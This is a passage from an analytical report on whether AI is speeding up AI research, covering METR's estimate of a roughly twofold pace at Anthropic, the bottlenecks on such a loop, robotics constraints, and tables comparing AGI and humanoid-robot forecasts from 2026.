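Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main finding of METR's 5 November report, that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

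METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in compute isn't the cause. Rodriguez adds that METR thinks a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also accepts that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is. Anthropic may simply have benefited from a late switch to large-scale reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggested.

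Even so, the finding surprised well-informed people. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's published estimates had also risen, from at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in its document on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

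A doubling of the pace isn't an explosion, and it doesn't show that r is above 1, because r describes what would happen if compute stopped growing and Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. A one-off gain from giving every researcher a good assistant would look the same until it levelled off. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

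OpenAI says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that automation played a smaller part in the recent fall in its pretraining loss. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different companies and OpenAI's covers only one stage of training.

### Why writing the code is not the same as speeding up research

Other measures of AI's contribution give much larger numbers than METR's. Several come from Cunningham and colleagues, who collected what the companies have published.

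| Measure | Increase | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models | 100-fold in six months | Use of AI, whatever comes of it |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Up to 12-fold | Quick guesses about one's own work |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold | Lines of code |
| Survey of Anthropic staff about Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | People's estimates of their productivity |
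| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2-fold | The same, for a wider group |
| METR's study of Anthropic | About 2-fold | How fast the models improve |

The measures at the top count what goes into research, and the last one counts what comes out. An engineer can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, because someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is:

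1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, which is close to what METR found. Even if AI did that half instantly, the whole job would still go only twice as fast. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI writes nearly all its code while its research goes less than twice as fast as before.

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator of rapid gains in ability, and suggest that planners rethink slow forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. This is a sensible warning sign for governments to watch, but the same formula implies that automating the last few tasks increases speed the most. If AI does its share of the work instantly, going from 50% to 60% automated raises the speed of research from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while going from 90%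 to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. Progress could therefore seem steady for years and then accelerate sharply, provided that chips don't become the new limit.

AI is moving beyond coding to the tasks around it. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it could choose and train models, label data, watch experiments and restart the ones that failed, often with 20 to 50 other agents working under it. One agent cost about $6 an hour, which the testers compared with the work of a junior engineer. That comparison comes from enthusiastic users and leaves out the cost of a person checking the results.

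Judgment about what to try next is harder to automate, but AI is improving there as well. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still advances research mainly by helping people, not yet through contributions made entirely by AI. METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

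The gap Naam found between benchmarks and companies' own research tasks is a reason to doubt that AI is about to do long research projects alone. The gap doesn't contradict METR's finding, because he used little data from Anthropic, which had not published figures of the same quality.

### A loop that improves only some abilities

A feedback loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at everything. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate in tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics, while AI improves slowly at other work. The acceleration that Epoch AI measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which is consistent with their view.

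The loop could also slow once the easy improvements have been made. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Other improvements have a fixed limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the bottleneck.

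AI that is good only at research with checkable results could still discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very little experience, which would help with almost everything else. This possibility is the main reason an acceleration confined to programming would matter for AGI, but nobody knows how likely it is.

### What the loop would do for robots

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software loop from slower loops in which AI also improves chip technology and chip production. Robots depend on all three kinds of progress, but a software loop would speed up only some of the work on them.

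Control would benefit first, because a company can send a better policy to every compatible robot on the day it is ready. Better learning algorithms would also reduce the shortage of data. If a policy needed only a tenth of Goldberg's 876 million hours of recordings, a fleet of 10,000 robots could collect the data in 18 months instead of 15 years. Astra became skilled with robot arms without any training on robot data, so faster progress in general-purpose models would probably help robots even if that was not the goal.

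However, the loop suits programming better than it suits handling objects. An AI researcher can test a new sorting program thousands of times a minute and know for certain whether it works. Skills a robot learns in simulation can fail on real objects, so the final tests must happen on real robots, at normal speed.

AI could also design better hands, gears and motors, and compare thousands of versions on a computer before anyone makes one. Proving that a part will last still takes time. A machine that bends a wire twice a second takes nearly four months to reach 20 million bends, the number Reflex wants its wires to survive.

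AI would speed up mines and factories least. Suppose it takes six years to go from a research idea to making a million robots a year, with one year for software and design and five for suppliers, factories and safety approval. Doing the software and design ten times as fast would save less than 11 months. AI could help managers plan the other five years better, but concrete would still need time to set and suppliers would still have to install their machines.

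If AI that improves its own software produced a robot control program in 2029 that could do most household and warehouse jobs, the program could run only on robots that already existed. Even if humanoid output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, factories would have made about 750,000 by the end of 2029, and many of those would have hands too crude for the work. If all of them worked 20 hours a day at full human speed, they would replace about 2.6 million full-time workers, far less than 1% of the people who do physical work.

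## What forecasters expected at the end of 2026

Forecasts that leave out physical work mostly give earlier dates than forecasts that include it, as we would expect if software can improve faster than factories can build robots. The dates for desk work alone still range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different milestones.

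### Forecasts with and without physical work

The late end of that range comes from the expert panel on which Benjamin Todd sat. The panel's demanding definition of AGI, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

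The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mainly forecasts an earlier milestone called Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was about mid-2030. In a summer update, the group said its dates had become slightly earlier. It also said the dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be too early if regulation or an agreed slowdown delayed progress.

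On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general" AI, which needs no robot, was September 2027 in the second half of 2026, compared with June 2028 earlier in the year. The median for general AI, which must also assemble the model Ferrari, was November 2030. That date has hardly moved since GPT-4o was a leading model, when the median was about mid-2030, according to Longterm Wiki. Forecasters may think the model car is now the main obstacle.

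Company leaders give the earliest dates but rarely say whether those dates cover physical work. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people "at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis's latest forecast, from October 2026, was two or three years.

The table also includes two other sources. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median from its 2025 survey, which limited HLMI to cognitive tasks. In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running without people.

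| Physical work | Forecaster and date of forecast | Target | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Excluded | Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Excluded | Lifland, spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Excluded | AI Futures Project survey, 2025 | Better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
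| Excluded | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical occupations | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Excluded | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical occupations | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| One task | Metaculus, second half of 2026 | General AI, including the model car | November 2030 |
| Included | Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Within 10 years |
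| Included | Lee | Self-sufficient AI | In about 50 years |
| Included | AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Included | AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Not specified | Amodei, 2025 | Better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Not specified | Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

The expert panel made its forecasts before GPT-6 Astra appeared and before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025, the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel also expected slower progress in software than METR's trend implies. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Going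 from there to eight hours would take about five months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and less than ten at the older doubling time of seven months.

This makes 2050 look too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because doing well-specified software tasks is much easier than outperforming leading professionals in every desk occupation. Lee bases his late date on different evidence. He has written about self-driving cars and pavement robots for years and found that practical barriers always make them take longer than people expect.

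### How the AI Futures Project reaches 2028

The AI Futures Project now relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its simple version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of months that the uplift's excess over 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift was 2 in the summer of 2026, that d is 5, and that Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028.

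The result depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for the current uplift, and starting there delays the milestone until about 2030. Starting from Anthropic staff's estimate of 4, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, brings it forward to spring 2027. The project gets similar dates by extrapolating time horizons and company revenue. This agreement provides less support than three independent methods would, because the same few people chose the important numbers for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. A third member of the team thought the model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

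The model also estimates how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI goes from Automated Coder to superintelligence in about a year, according to the AI Futures Project. Lowering one setting, how quickly AI gets better at choosing research projects, to Lifland's value lengthens this to 1.75 years. Very fast takeoffs are less likely in the summer version because a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms. Metaculus forecasters expect 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but the middle half of their distribution runs from about eight months to almost ten years. They are therefore much less certain about how long the transition will take than about when it will start.

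### Why full automation came 69 years after HLMI

The 2023 survey's dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour are inconsistent if respondents took the definitions literally, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

Question wording explains some of the gap. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. That leaves at least 54 years of the gap unexplained.

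Respondents may well have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, as Grace and colleagues suggest. Even so, AI researchers haven't generally expected physical jobs to take a century to automate. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry and drive trucks within about 11 years.

Some respondents may also have added time for adoption. If half of them added several decades, the median would have been much later.

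Probably all three effects contributed, and the survey can't separate them. The answers about full automation were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Nothing in robotics that year justified such a change. By December 2024 the gap between the two dates had shrunk from more than a century to 56 years. The gap was always much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. They disagreed mainly about how long the last and hardest jobs would take to automate, which is the part of the forecast with the least evidence.

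The survey's software forecasts have proved too late, by about 24 years in the case of mathematics. Respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model, and coding agents already do both. The survey's 2047 forecast is therefore a poor guide to when AI will do desk work. Its dates for physical work are not obviously too late, because progress in robotics hasn't been as surprising.

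### What the robotics forecasts of 2026 predict

The boldest forecast came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in January 2026 that robots would reach human-level abilities in some respects "this year". He did not list the abilities, so nobody can score the forecast. If they included ordinary housework, the forecast will fail unless robots improve greatly in December.

Other robotics executives talk about a "ChatGPT moment", a breakthrough like the one that made chatbots widely useful in 2022. Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics expects it by the end of 2027 and broad use of robots four to five years later. CFi.CN's *Unitree CEO称人形机器人将迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026) reports that the founder of another robotics start-up expects it around 2028, with robots able to do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks.

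Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) reports that the research firm Interact Analysis expects the commercial turning point in 2032. For 2035, the firm forecasts more than 700,000 shipments and $15bn in revenue, or about $21,000 a robot. It is cautious because sales have run far ahead of use. The firm's *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) found that real-world use grew by only 10% in 2025. Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) reports that another research firm, Gartner, predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids doing production work in factories and supply chains by 2028.

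| Forecaster | What should happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Robots with some human-level abilities | 2026 |
| Wang Xiaogang | Breakthrough in robot control | End of 2027 |
| Wang Xiaogang | Broad use | 2031 to 2032 |
| Start-up founder | Robots do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks | About 2028 |
| Gartner | Fewer than 20 companies use humanoids in production | 2028 |
| Interact Analysis | Commercial turning point for humanoids | 2032 |
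| Brooks | Robot dexterity still "pathetic" compared with human hands | Beyond 2036 |

Many of these forecasts could come true together. A laboratory could make the breakthrough in 2027 while only 15 companies use humanoids in production a year later, and Wang Xiaogang himself expects a delay of several years. Brooks's forecast about hands could also fit with the others if robots with clumsy grippers are good enough for most jobs. The forecasts conflict most clearly over production. Musk's target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 is about a million a year, more than Interact Analysis expects worldwide in 2035.

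### Wang Xingxing's changing forecast

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, spoke at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, the day after his company's shares began trading. Some reports said he expected robots' "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years and others said up to a decade, but both figures came from the same sentence. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives two to three years as Wang's fastest case and "5 or even 10 years at the slowest". *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (Global Times, 2026) reported only the fast case, which it said applied "under ideal conditions".

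By October he had dropped the slow case. At a Shanghai industry fair that opened on 12 October, he said the turning point could come within a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). His reason was GPT-6, which Unitree had been trying on many kinds of robot with very good results. He thought GPT-7, due in 2027, might remove the remaining bottlenecks. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". Ten days later, he widened the range to one to three years, Global Times reports.

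He had also forecast one to three years in August 2025, according to Insider.gr's *Unitree*. His October 2026 forecast was therefore the same as 14 months earlier, and the change since August 2026 was partly a return to his earlier optimism.

GPT-6 is a reason to expect faster progress, since general-purpose models could hardly control a robot arm before September. But it doesn't address the problem Wang emphasised in August. Global Times quotes him as saying that a robot's hand almost reaches an object and then can't correct the last small error because it lacks tactile feedback. He called this the biggest bottleneck in the field. Astra still fails at many tasks that depend on contact.

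Wang also has money at stake, although that doesn't fully explain his forecasts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he gave his cautious speech on a day when Unitree's shares fell about 19%, so he wasn't simply trying to raise the share price. In October the company was more cautious than its founder. It warned that the industry was still in the early stages of commercialisation and that Unitree's shares were trading at 388 times earnings, about ten times the industry average, according to Global Times.

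### Observations that would separate the camps

Several measurements over the next two years should bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. Wang and Gartner set the thresholds for their own forecasts. The others are judgements about what each side ought to expect.

| Observation | Latest figure | Supports early dates | Supports late dates | Check at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model on a real robot does tasks that require letting go and regrasping, such as unscrewing a cap | 0% | Above 80% | Below 20% | End of 2027 |
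| An outside tester runs Wang's test in 50 ordinary homes | No result | 80% of tasks in 40 homes | Under half of tasks in most homes | October 2028 |
| Companies using humanoids in production | Mostly pilots | 20 or more | Fewer than 20 | End of 2028 |
| Humanoids shipped in a year | Over 50,000 expected in 2026 | 200,000 | Under 100,000 | End of 2028 |
| Freelance projects AI completes to a client's standard (Remote Labor Index) | 41% | Above 80% | Below 60% | End of 2027 |
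| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve, compared with 2024–25 | About 2 times | 4 times | Still about 2 times | End of 2027 |

The regrasping test should be the most informative about robots, because retries don't help a model that never succeeds. Shipments are less informative, because entertainers and laboratories could buy most of the robots whether the 2028 total is 200,000 (annual doubling from 50,000) or about 90,000 (steady growth to Interact Analysis's 2035 figure). Shipments would be more informative if the share going to factories and warehouses rose well above the 18% that Counterpoint found in the first half of 2026.

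The last two rows concern AI without a body. A high score on the freelance projects would be hard to reconcile with a median forecast of 2050 for desk work, even though those projects come with full instructions. The pace at Anthropic is relevant to whether AGI will arrive suddenly. If it is still about double at the end of 2027, AI has probably given researchers a one-off boost. If it has doubled again without a matching increase in compute, the feedback loop is getting stronger.
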